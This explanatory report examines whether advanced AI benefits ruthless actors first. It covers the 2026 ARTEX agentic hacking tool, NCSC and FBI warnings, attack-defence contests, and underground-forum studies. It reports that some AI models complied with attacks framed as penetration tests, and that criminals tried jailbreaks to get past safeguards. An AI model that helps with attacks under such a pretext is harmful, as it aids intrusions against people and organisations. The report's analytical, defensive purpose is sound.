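# Would Advanced AI First Serve the Most Ruthless Actors?

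## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, search computer networks for weaknesses, hold convincing conversations and work through long tasks with little supervision. Some researchers and AI developers expect the first large gains from these systems to go to actors with few scruples, such as criminals, aggressive states, and firms that put profit before safety. They also say an early lead could shape what follows, because money and power make it easier to gain more of both. The answer affects practical decisions, such as whether a developer should release a powerful model to everyone at once or to a few trusted users first.

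A ruthless actor is a person, group, firm or state that accepts serious harm to others, or breaks rules others keep, for gain. The term describes conduct rather than nationality or type of organisation, so the same government or company can be ruthless in some dealings and not in others.

The claim is mostly about general-purpose models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write text, answer questions and produce computer code. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts. Most people who use a frontier model don't have a copy of it. They send requests over the internet to a company, which can refuse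 the requests or close their accounts.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot recall it afterwards, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and nobody monitors how they use it. In late 2025 the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out many steps of a task by itself, such as running a program, reading the result and choosing the next step. Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, and it excludes harm the system causes against its users' wishes.

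### Where the idea comes from

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) worked out much of the reasoning in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, after a workshop in Oxford. They started from three properties of AI systems. A trained system can do a task faster or more cheaply than a person. More computing power, or more copies, lets it do the task many more times. And software spreads easily, since copying a program costs far less than building a factory. So more people can carry out a given kind of attack, those who already could can do so more often, and victims who were once not worth the trouble become worth attacking. Their main example was spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages tailored to one person. A good message used to take hours of skilled research, so criminals had to choose between sending a few convincing messages and many crude ones, a trade-off that automation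 weakens.

None of this implies that ruthless actors benefit first. In one of the report's invented scenarios, big corporations and parts of some governments adopt AI tools for finding software flaws, and their systems become safer. A year or two later, organised criminals adopt the same tools and extort €300 each from tens of millions of people, mostly through unpatched older phones, laptops and household devices. Brundage and colleagues did not settle whether attackers or defenders would prevail in the long run, and they expected any equilibrium in a particular field to be short-lived. They also set aside the "race to the bottom" in which competing developers neglect safety, so their analysis covers only part of the claim.

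Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was one of the report's 26 authors. He returned to the subject in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, building on a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who feared that new technologies would bring "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Killing on a very large scale requires both the wish and the skill, and Amodei thinks the two may be negatively correlated, because someone able to make and release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined character and a promising career to lose. As rare exceptions, he names the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, who apparently carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. A sufficiently capable AI system could break the correlation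 by guiding an angry person of ordinary ability through work that once took years of training.

Amodei also raises what he considers the best objection, that people who are able to make such a weapon may still be unlikely to do it. Most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a project of several months, and a contagious weapon endangers its maker and is hard to aim. He replies that motives change, that ideologically driven terrorists do put in the time, and that even a very rare motive needs to arise only once. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that AI really does supply the missing skill, which researchers have tried to test with novices in a laboratory. The argument also supports only part of the claim about ruthless actors. It shows how AI might serve destructive aims, but a person who releases a plague for its own sake gains nothing that most people would call a benefit,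 so we can infer little from it about who gets rich or powerful.

For that, one has to turn to Amodei's separate discussion of seizing power, a danger he thinks is probably the greater of the two. The actors there are strong already. He worries about those with the most access to AI, the most political power to start with, or a record of repression, and he ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, then AI companies. (He admits that the last entry is awkward for someone who runs one.)

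### Three readings and four conditions

The strongest version of the claim is that powerful AI makes skilled, obedient labour cheap, and that whoever can use this labour without asking permission, checking for errors or answering for damage will be the first to turn it into money or power. On this view, scrupulous rivals fall behind or drop their scruples, and by the time laws and defences arrive, the early winners can influence both.

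That argument claims that ruthless actors benefit earliest, that they benefit most, and that they gain an advantage that decides later history. Each claim could be true or false separately. In the phone-extortion scenario of 2018, for example, large corporations benefit before the criminals do. The criminals may still gain more from the tools, for a while, than the owners of old phones ever do. Their gain does not decide later history, because countermeasures in operating systems and browsers end the outbreak, though millions more devices are broken.

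For the full claim to hold, four conditions must all favour ruthless actors.

| Condition | What must be true | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Ruthless actors can run capable models about as early as others | Criminal operations on stolen, resold or downloaded models close to the frontier | Long periods in which only vetted users have the best models; account closures that end an operation |
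| Use | They turn access into results they could not otherwise have had | Trials comparing people with and without AI; unskilled people completing skilled crimes | Attempts that fail at steps where AI is no help |
| Net gain | They gain more than AI gives to their targets, to protectors and to lawful users | Losses that keep rising although defenders have the same tools | Faster repairs, more arrests, lawful gains far larger than the losses |
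| Persistence | The gain outlasts the response to it | A lead that grows, or that lets its holder block others | Patches, imitation or new laws that erase the gain |

The statement that ruthless actors benefit earliest requires only that they get access to advanced AI and use it sooner than lawful users do. The statement that they benefit most also requires a net gain, and the one about history also requires persistence.

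Use depends on uplift, which is how much more someone can achieve with AI than with other available tools. A thief who asks a chatbot for a script he could have found with a search engine has access to AI but gets no uplift from it. Crime statistics are a poor measure of uplift because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a rise in recorded cyberattacks could reflect either AI assistance or better detection.

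Ruthless actors' net gain can be measured against that of their targets and the people who protect those targets, or against that of everyone who uses AI lawfully. Writers on the subject easily confuse the two comparisons. AI may well give fraudsters an advantage over their victims while benefiting lawful users as a whole far more. Someone guarding a bank needs the first comparison, but the claim that the ruthless benefit *most* requires the second.

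Access and persistence are in tension. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyzes the arguments about AI risk in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. One premise it identifies in the case made by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, is that breakthroughs spread through the industry too fast for any single actor to keep a decisive advantage. The same fast spread also puts capable models into criminal hands. An actor who relies on it for access will find that everyone else has caught up too, and one who hopes to keep a lead must start near the frontier, where there are few actors of any kind. Amodei counters that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so the leader's margin could widen until nobody can close it. *Why They Disagree* finds that the two sides in such debates differ over forecasts and over what causes what, but seldom over present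 facts. Those differences matter most for persistence.

### Reasons to expect ruthless actors to gain first

The simplest reason advanced AI might serve the most ruthless actors first is that they have fewer rules to follow. A hospital that wants AI to guard its network must find the money and staff, fit the new tool to old equipment and satisfy its regulators. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), lists cost, a shortage of AI skills, outdated frameworks and fragmented regulation among the obstacles for defenders. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

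How many errors attackers and defenders can tolerate matters at least as much. A thief who tries fifty networks succeeds if an agent breaks into one of them, but no hospital can use a defensive agent that shuts down the wrong machine once in fifty attempts. Bengio and colleagues note that defenders in critical sectors hesitate to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to assure their quality, a constraint attackers do not face.

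Ruthless aims also tend to be narrow, and narrow aims are easier to automate. Brundage and colleagues observed that AI does best on tasks that give quick signals of progress and require little common sense or wider understanding of the world. Getting past a password fits that description well, unlike running a fair court system. But plenty of lawful work is narrow too, and a government that wants to control a population has a very broad task.

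Amodei adds a reason specific to repression. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some people refuse. Machines that obey would remove that limit on autocrats' power.

Ruthless conduct could also spread by imitation, even if few actors began with it. Anthropic runs filters that block help with biological weapons, and Amodei writes that for some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. A competitor that drops its filters saves that money, which puts pressure on the others to follow. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over five years. Competition between developers or states scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied for the highest score in the survey. Weapons and cyberattacks were also among the top five, as was the centralisation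 of power. These ratings are opinions about expected harm, though, and don't cover who would profit from it.

### Reasons to doubt it

Most criminals have too little money to build a frontier model and must use what others sell, leak or give away, so they start out behind the leading laboratories. Many also lack skill, and in the cyberattacks that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, people still had to split the operation into manageable pieces and step in when the system went wrong. Lack of skill has become somewhat less of an obstacle, however. GAO describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to mount a widespread attack with stolen passwords, and underground markets sell ready-made AI hacking tools.

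Dependence on lawful suppliers is another weakness. Security researchers have found experimental malware that, while running, uses an AI service to write code that evades antivirus software. The malware loses that ability when the provider suspends the account. Attackers can get around this, however. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the NCSC's finding that attackers behind recent agent-driven incidents could rely on cheap open models or illegal resellers of AI access.

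Finally, lawful use of AI is far larger than criminal use. By late 2025, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, and criminals can only be a small fraction of them. This is strong evidence against the idea that ruthless actors benefit most in total, but it doesn't rule out a catastrophe caused by one user or a seizure of power by a small group with early access.

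All four objections apply most strongly to small criminals. A ruthless government or large company has its own capital, expert staff and lawful suppliers, and its restraints are law, public scrutiny and the reluctance of its employees. So the objections are weakest for the actors most likely to make lasting gains.

### The unsettled balance between attack and defence

The offence-defence balance is how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to protect, given equal resources. Researchers have studied AI's effect on this balance most closely in computer security, where Bengio and colleagues decline to say whether attackers or defenders will gain the advantage. An AI system that finds a flaw in a program is as useful for repairing the flaw as for exploiting it. They write that how the balance develops depends partly on choices about who gets access to models, which research receives funding,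 and what standards apply to deployment.

Familiar arguments favour both attackers and defenders. Attackers need to find only one flaw, while defenders must close them all. But an attack usually takes several steps, and defenders can catch the intruder at each one, as the first update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on live hacking competitions in which AI agents attacked and defended computers. The agents' success rates at attack and defence were not statistically different when a defence counted only if it kept the service running. This is evidence against a built-in advantage for attackers, but both sides in a competition work under the same constraints, unlike a hospital and the thieves who attack it.

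The answer may change over time. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes a growing imbalance in the attackers' favour that defensive AI could correct in the long run. If so, ruthless actors would benefit only at first. The answer may also differ among defenders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points to poorly funded organisations with old equipment, and to whole countries cut off from the best models by price or export controls. They face attackers with AI and have no comparable defence, whatever the balance is for a large technology company.

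In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously. In December, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had done so against a well-protected simulated company network, in which the testers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had planted no route for an attack. Attacks outside the laboratory appear to have changed less. In early November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), software makers were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Later that month, the NCSC described agent-driven attacks that used known weaknesses and common tools, but were faster and more persistent than before. Such attacks take advantage of delayed repairs, so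 an organisation that installs its updates promptly leaves attackers much less to find.

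## Criminals using hacking agents: the ARTEX attacks of 2026

In the summer of 2026, a free tool called ARTEX gave criminals an easy way to attack other people's networks with AI agents. Its developer said he had made it for penetration testing, in which specialists break into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. He used the account name Autumn-27 on the code-sharing website GitHub. Journalists have identified him as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, as Greig reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026).

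A user of ARTEX states a goal in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents turns it into commands and runs them with little further input. The tool contains no model of its own, so the user connects one, which can be Anthropic's Claude, an OpenAI model or one of several cheaper alternatives. The FBI notice *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that Chinese models were the most common choice in the attackers' installations that investigators examined. The Flash models of the Chinese company DeepSeek were used most. They were capable and fairly cheap, and they complied without visible resistance when the user described the job as a penetration test. Attackers therefore didn't need the best models to get started.

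### From release to removal

Greig dates the tool's release to August 2026, while the FBI dates it to July. July fits the other dates better. According to the FBI, the project collected between 1,500 and 2,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) within ten weeks, and the developer withdrew it on 8 October, which was ten weeks after 30 July. The FBI also dates the first malicious use to August at the latest, so attackers adopted the tool within weeks.

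On 8 October the developer posted a statement that malicious actors had abused ARTEX. He denied responsibility for their crimes and took the code down. By then other people had copied it, and some had published altered or translated versions. A commercial edition, ARTEX PRO, was also circulating. The developer couldn't recall what was already distributed, just as the maker of an open-weight model can't recall a model that others have downloaded.

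In its notice of 13 November, the FBI reported that some intruders had gone from picking a target to holding administrator-level access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers seeking money stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions. Other attackers broke into a backup service run by ConnectWise, which sells software for managing computer systems, and used it to try to reach the company's customers.

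Two versions of the FBI's text differ on how far those intruders got. In one, the break-in gave access to more than 2,250 customer accounts. The other, reprinted six days later in the Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions only attempts to sign in to them. It is safer to treat 2,250 as the number of accounts the intruders tried to enter than as the number of victims.

Some of the users worked for governments. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed actors, Greig reports, and Amazon found several China-linked groups running their own campaigns. In one campaign, the attackers stole credentials for AI services, charged their AI use to the stolen accounts, and used those accounts to look for more credentials. Press reports also connected ARTEX to a break-in at the European Commission in October.

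A second notice, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), followed on 5 December. (A White House order requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) The notice describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks, and adds law enforcement to the list of targets, in campaigns that began in October or earlier. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) points out that the FBI did not name the targeted agencies or announce any arrests or charges. The same week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal, state and local bodies and at operators of critical infrastructure.

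People still choose the targets and supervise the agents in these campaigns, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a news summary of the December notice.

### What the counts of installations can prove

The most widely repeated figure from the FBI's first notice was that researchers could see at least 1,600 ARTEX consoles on the open internet in early November. A console is the control panel of an installation. Its owner can hide it behind a firewall, but many don't. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026), written for Censys, a company that scans the internet, reported 1,465 computers with a visible console. In December, The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reported that researchers had found 8,427 internet addresses with a console, nine in ten of them for the first time after the developer removed the code.

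The larger figure is a running total of addresses seen between 1 June and 24 November, so it doesn't mean that five times as many people were using ARTEX by December. The total can include the same installation twice if it moved to a new address, and it still includes installations that their owners shut down in September.

A visible console shows only that somebody installed the software and left the panel open to view, not that they attacked anyone. The owner may be a penetration tester, a researcher studying the tool or a student who read about it in the news, and publicity after the removal probably attracted many curious people as well as criminals. At least a tenth of the installations in the early November scan sat alongside other malicious tools, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. This suggests criminal use, but honest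 testers keep many of the same tools on their machines. The count could also be too low, because it leaves out every installation behind a firewall, where a careful criminal would put his. The figures do show that taking the code down failed to stop its spread.

### Why attackers can use AI more freely

Penetration testers and security teams could download ARTEX as easily as thieves could, and connect it to the same models. If the thieves got more out of it, the reason must lie in what each side can do with an agent. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, offered such a reason in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), published in September, before either FBI notice. He began from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive problems are political.

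An attacker can clearly tell whether a method of entry worked and whether software planted on the victim's machine is reporting back. Automated systems do well with such clear feedback because they can try something, read the result and adjust. Defenders often lack this feedback. If a month passes without a break-in after a firewall change, the change may have worked, or perhaps nobody tried to get in.

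Defenders also risk more when they fail. A failed attack usually leaves the attacker no worse off, but a defender works on the live system, where a faulty repair can cut off remote access for the whole staff or stop part of the business. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, because the damage can be so large and success is so hard to measure. To some directors, a botched defence that shuts down the company's computers would look much like an attack, though "the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone", as Martin quotes Chismon.

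As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that an attacker sends agents against 1,000 targets and a defender lets agents make 1,000 changes to live systems. In each case, something dramatic happens 0.5% of the time.

| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Automated actions | 1,000 attempts at $2 each | 1,000 changes |
| What happens in 0.5% of cases | 5 break-ins | 5 outages |
| Money per case | $5,000 gained | $50,000 lost |
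| Result | $25,000 taken for $2,000 spent, a profit of $23,000 | $250,000 lost, before counting any good the changes do |

In this example, the attacker makes a large profit with an agent that fails 99.5% of the time, while the defender loses a quarter of a million dollars using one that works 99.5% of the time. The attacker would still break even with one success in 2,500 attempts. Each change the defender automates has an expected outage cost of $250 (0.5% of $50,000), so automation pays only if the change prevents more than $250 of expected damage. Suppose a change closes a flaw that has a 0.5% chance of leading to a break-in. If the break-in would cost the firm $20,000, the change prevents $100 of expected damage, and the firm should leave it to a person. If the break-in would cost $200,000, the change prevents $1,000 of expected damage, and automating it is clearly worthwhile.

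Defenders can therefore gain from automation, but they must pick the right places for it. People also cause outages, and a firm whose engineers break something in one change out of 200 loses nothing by giving the work to an agent with the same record. It also helps if mistakes are easy to undo. If each outage lasted a few minutes and cost $1,000, the expected cost per change would fall from $250 to $5. The NCSC tells organisations to consider five things before they automate a defensive action: its reversibility, its reach, its impact, how critical the affected system is and how predictable the result will be. Martin reports that Chismon would start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for human analysts. The NCSC is building a system of defensive agents for government networks, called Cyber Shield, though Chismon concedes that making autonomous defence safe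 enough to deploy is an unsolved problem.

The FBI goes somewhat further, recommending in its December notice that organisations automate basic containment, such as cancelling stolen credentials and cutting off affected machines, and have staff review the action afterwards. This is compatible with Chismon's argument if wrongly isolating a laptop is a small and temporary loss. Wrongly isolating a machine that runs a hospital's intensive care unit would be harder to accept. But waiting for someone to approve each step is also risky when an intruder needs less than three hours.

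The attacker loses little from a failed attempt only as long as nobody catches him. The attacker in the example earns $23 per attempt on average. If he would pay $1 million to stay out of prison, the risk of prison outweighs that profit once he is caught more often than about once in 43,000 attempts. Better policing could therefore narrow the imbalance even if defensive AI did not improve, but the FBI had no arrests to announce in December.

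### Testing the argument in a contest

*Cybersecurity AI*, the study of live hacking contests, bears directly on this argument. It reports 23 matches on a commercial training platform. In each 15-minute match, both teams received identical computers with the same flaws. Each team had one agent to attack the other side's computer and another to defend its own. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

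Each match had two teams, giving 46 results for each role. The attacking agent got into the opposing computer in 13 of them (28.3%). The defending agent repaired at least one flaw in 25 (54.3%), but the team's services also stayed fully available in only 11 of those (23.9% of all results), and in only 7 (15.2%) did they stay available with no enemy getting in. Neither of these stricter rates differs significantly from the attackers' rate, so defence appears clearly ahead only when any repair counts as a success.

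The researchers read this as near-parity, but the sample is too small for much confidence in either direction. They estimate that attack led working defence by about 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 14 points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. The setting also helped the defenders, who began with full administrative control of their machines while the attackers began with only an address. Fifteen minutes is short for an attack with several stages, and 12 of the 23 matches ended in draws. The agents sometimes needed human help. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software they tested, and the paper urges defenders to adopt tools of this kind.

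The experiment supports Chismon in one respect. Of the 25 teams whose agents repaired something, 14 failed to keep their services fully available. The defending agents often changed correct settings and broke things in the process. Chismon had warned about this damage, and it happened even on simple machines that no business depended on.

Most of his argument would hold even if attackers and defenders succeeded equally often. This kind of contest compares success rates, and defenders lose only points for downtime, whereas he is concerned with what each side loses when it fails. In the worked example, the two rates are identical, but the results still differ by more than a quarter of a million dollars.

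### Whether attacks have increased

If attackers can use AI more freely, attacks should be rising. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that frontier AI could transform hacking and defence within months. Software makers then released fixes at record rates. Martin noted that by late September nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

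Two months later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*). Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents, and ARTEX was the tool mentioned most often. According to Faisal (2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*), some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold for later use.

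These findings conflict less than they seem to. The September observation covered all cyberattacks, while the NCSC's covered only those involving AI. If criminals use agents for attacks they would have carried out anyway, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises even if the total doesn't. The rise may also have only just begun in September. Either way, the NCSC's announcement is good evidence that attackers have adopted agents, but weaker evidence that they are stealing more than before.

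The longest public series comes from *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects published reports of attacks in which the attackers are stated or credibly suspected to have used AI. By 17 November it listed 289.

| Year | Reported incidents | Incidents in which AI carried out attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

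The website's compilers warn that they count only what people noticed and wrote up. Interest in AI attacks has grown enormously since 2023, AI developers now look for misuse by their own customers and publish what they find, and security companies have a commercial incentive to mention AI when they describe an attack. Any of these would raise the totals even if the number of attacks stayed the same. The compilers also grade only about half of the entries as confirmed, and just 57 rest on two or more independent publishers. The series includes more than conventional hacking. All five entries for 2023 involve faked voices or faces used for fraud and impersonation.

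The change in the kind of incident is more informative than the totals. AI did some of the attacking itself in 16% of the reported incidents in 2025 and 45% in 2026. More publicity for AI crime in general wouldn't by itself produce that shift, although editors may well prefer stories about autonomous hackers to stories about criminals who used a chatbot to correct their spelling. Fully autonomous attacks remain uncommon, with 25 in the whole list.

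None of these sources measures how much money attackers have made with AI or how much they would have made without it, so the claim that AI increased their earnings is the weakest part of the case.

### Old weaknesses, cheaper attacks

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that these attacks exploited old weaknesses, that the agents' tools let the typical attacker do nothing he couldn't do already, and that good ordinary practice would prevent nearly everything the NCSC has seen. Yet the NCSC also describes ARTEX and five similar tools as an uplift in capability. An agent works faster than a person, searches more thoroughly, learns immediately from a failed attempt and costs little to run on many targets at the same time.

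Both statements can be true because AI can give attackers uplift by lowering costs. A skilled intruder could always have found an old password on a small company's website, but the search was rarely worth the time. An agent that can do it for $2 makes even small targets worth searching. According to the FBI, ARTEX is particularly good at finding weaknesses in systems that get less attention than an organisation's main products, such as websites for suppliers and old services. Many organisations were safe mainly because they weren't worth a criminal's time. They are now losing that protection, as Brundage and colleagues foresaw in 2018. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving so many weaknesses in place.

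The FBI makes the stronger claim that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex attacks on several targets at once. Its notice gives no figures for how many attackers were novices, and the state-backed groups certainly were not. So far, the clearest benefit has gone to the people the NCSC describes, who already knew how to carry out attacks and can now carry out many more.

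Fast, large-scale attacks existed long before AI agents. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) cites WannaCry, ransomware (software that locks files until the owner pays) that spread by itself to at least 3 million computers. A fast attack is therefore not necessarily the work of AI. But WannaCry entered every computer the same way, so a single repair was enough to stop it on any machine. The FBI's signs of an AI-driven attack include an intruder quickly altering failed requests and using passwords found along the way, and fixing one weakness does less to stop an intruder who can try others.

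How long the advantage lasts depends partly on how visible these attacks remain. They are noisy now because an agent makes many attempts in a short time and sets off alarms. The NCSC warns that makers of later tools may prioritize stealth. The models behind the tools are also improving, and an NCSC post from December is titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* (2026).

### Who benefited first

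An earlier NCSC forecast for the years to 2027 has held up well. The agency thought it almost certain that AI would help attackers exploit known flaws and that attacks on unpatched systems would increase.

Someone who predicted in 2023 that defenders would benefit before attackers would have a more mixed record. The prediction looks reasonable for software companies, which were fixing flaws at a record pace by the summer of 2026, before the NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks rise. If AI found many of those flaws, as seems likely, these companies did benefit first. AI developers who give defenders early access to their strongest models, as in Project Glasswing, are trying to widen that lead.

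The situation looks much worse for organisations that only use software. A fix protects them only after someone has installed it and checked that nothing else broke, and many of the weaknesses ARTEX found were not software flaws. For example, an employee has to remember that an abandoned account with a weak password exists before they can secure it. The attackers' agents could start searching for such accounts within weeks of the tool's release, while in September the NCSC was still advising defenders not to wait for agents of their own.

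## AI-assisted fraud compared with AI's lawful benefits

Attackers took up ARTEX within weeks of its release. Fraudsters have had far longer to work with AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and anyone with an internet connection could use it to write fluently in many languages. Fraudsters rely heavily on persuasive writing, so if criminals adopt AI early and take a big share of its benefits, one would expect to see this in fraud.

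### What criminals tell each other about AI

Two research teams have looked for evidence on underground forums, where hackers and fraudsters swap advice, tools and stolen data. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a Cambridge University collection of more than 100 million posts for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having a chatbot write a program from plain-language instructions). They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025, used software to sort them by subject, and read 3,203 of them closely. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other threads.

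The researchers found that forum members were very interested in chatbots but got few results from them. Members who could already program used chatbots as lawful programmers do, to save time on routine code. Beginners got little out of them, partly because they couldn't tell which part of a faulty program to fix, and partly because ready-made attack scripts already circulate on the forums. Many members asked for free access to chatbots sold for crime, such as WormGPT, but hardly any reported success with them. The apparent makers of one such product admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. After late 2024, members also complained that jailbreaks, the instructions that get a mainstream model to ignore its safeguards, usually stopped working within days.

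AI did catch on in schemes that were already largely automated, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money, running social media bots, and some kinds of romance fraud. One member described replying to targets in a cloned voice and, in very specific cases, using an artificial face on live video calls. But many of the smaller schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

AI also cost some spammers and scammers money. Spam websites lost visitors when Google began to put AI summaries above its search results, and romance scammers complained that their targets now talked to chatbots instead, or had grown suspicious of anyone they met online. A fraudster who uses AI well can therefore still earn less if everyone else is using it too.

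Hughes and colleagues later added threads up to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290. From January 2026, large numbers of forum members started using Claude for programming, at about the same time as the lawful software industry. Many announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Others cheated fellow members by selling them fake access to Claude.

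The researchers also noticed that searching for AI crime can easily mislead. When they had a language model select some of the threads, it returned mostly long discussions of vibe coding, which were rare in the collection as a whole, and missed more common uses that appeared in the random samples. Any list of AI-assisted crimes compiled by searching for them has the same problem.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) studied a single forum, Dread, in more detail. Dread is a discussion site on the Tor network, which hides its users' locations. The researchers collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments written in nine of its communities between February 2018 and January 2026, and assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud. Then they searched for 32 AI-related expressions.

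| Stage | What members discuss | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and malware | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card details | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Attacks on bank accounts | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
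| Extraction | Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The first three stages account for 97% of the AI mentions (the paper's text gives 86%, but its counts add up to 97%). Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI has saturated the communities that build up knowledge but has barely reached those that carry out frauds and launder the proceeds.

The contrast is real but smaller than the raw counts suggest. The banking and laundering communities write little about anything. If they mentioned AI at the average rate for the whole collection, they would have mentioned it about 52 times instead of 8. But one hacking community raises that average a lot, because it supplied 62% of all the mentions. At the rate among people who trade stolen cards, the expected number falls to 17. The forgers mention AI slightly more often than the people discussing methods of fraud, although forging a document comes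 later in the process. The clearest result is that hackers talk about AI much more than fraudsters do.

Criminals on Dread seem to have become interested in AI when the general public did, and some of them a good deal later. AI came up 1.4 times a month in the 58 months before ChatGPT's release and 29.1 times a month afterwards. The first mention in the banking community dates from May 2024, and the first among launderers from February 2025.

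However, these counts measure only how much people talk about AI. They include posts that make fun of ChatGPT and miss fraudsters who have it write every message but never mention it. Sundriyal and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether AI has little to offer at the later stages, hasn't reached them yet, or just isn't discussed there.

### Who stays off the forums

Anyone can join these forums, so they mostly attract people who need advice or customers. Organised gangs can train their own staff, and government hackers have even less reason to consult strangers. Hughes and colleagues deliberately left both groups out of their study. They also found almost no first-hand accounts of AI-generated voices or video in commercial fraud, and suspect that more professional operations do this kind of work.

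For fraud, that is a serious gap. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists cryptocurrency investment fraud as the costliest type, with reported losses of $7.2 billion. The FBI says criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia are largely behind it and force victims of human trafficking to run the scams. Their methods may never reach an English-language forum. These enterprises already have cheap, obedient labour, which complicates the idea that ruthless actors have the most to gain from it. AI would save them relatively little in wages, though it might let each captive worker handle more conversations in more languages.

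Hughes and colleagues reasonably defend forum evidence by pointing out that when earlier criminal techniques worked, people soon began selling tools and tutorials for them. If AI had transformed criminal business elsewhere, traces of it should have turned up on the forums. This argument is good for anything that criminals profit from selling, but weaker for methods that a gang would rather keep to itself.

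The data may also be out of date. The Dread collection ends in January 2026 and the Cambridge one on 10 July, about three weeks before the likely release date of ARTEX. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of AI agents running the logistics of cybercrime and no credible account of a chatbot discovering a new software flaw. That may well have been true of the period they studied, but criminals were using agents to break into networks within weeks of its end. Nobody has published a comparable study of fraud forums since.

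### Whether AI-written messages work

Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018 that AI would make convincing phishing messages cheap to produce. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They divided 101 participants into four groups and sent each a different kind of phishing email. Ordinary mass-produced emails got 12% of recipients to click on the link. Emails that human experts had tailored to the recipient got 54% to click, as did emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. When a person checked and corrected the AI system's work, 56% clicked.

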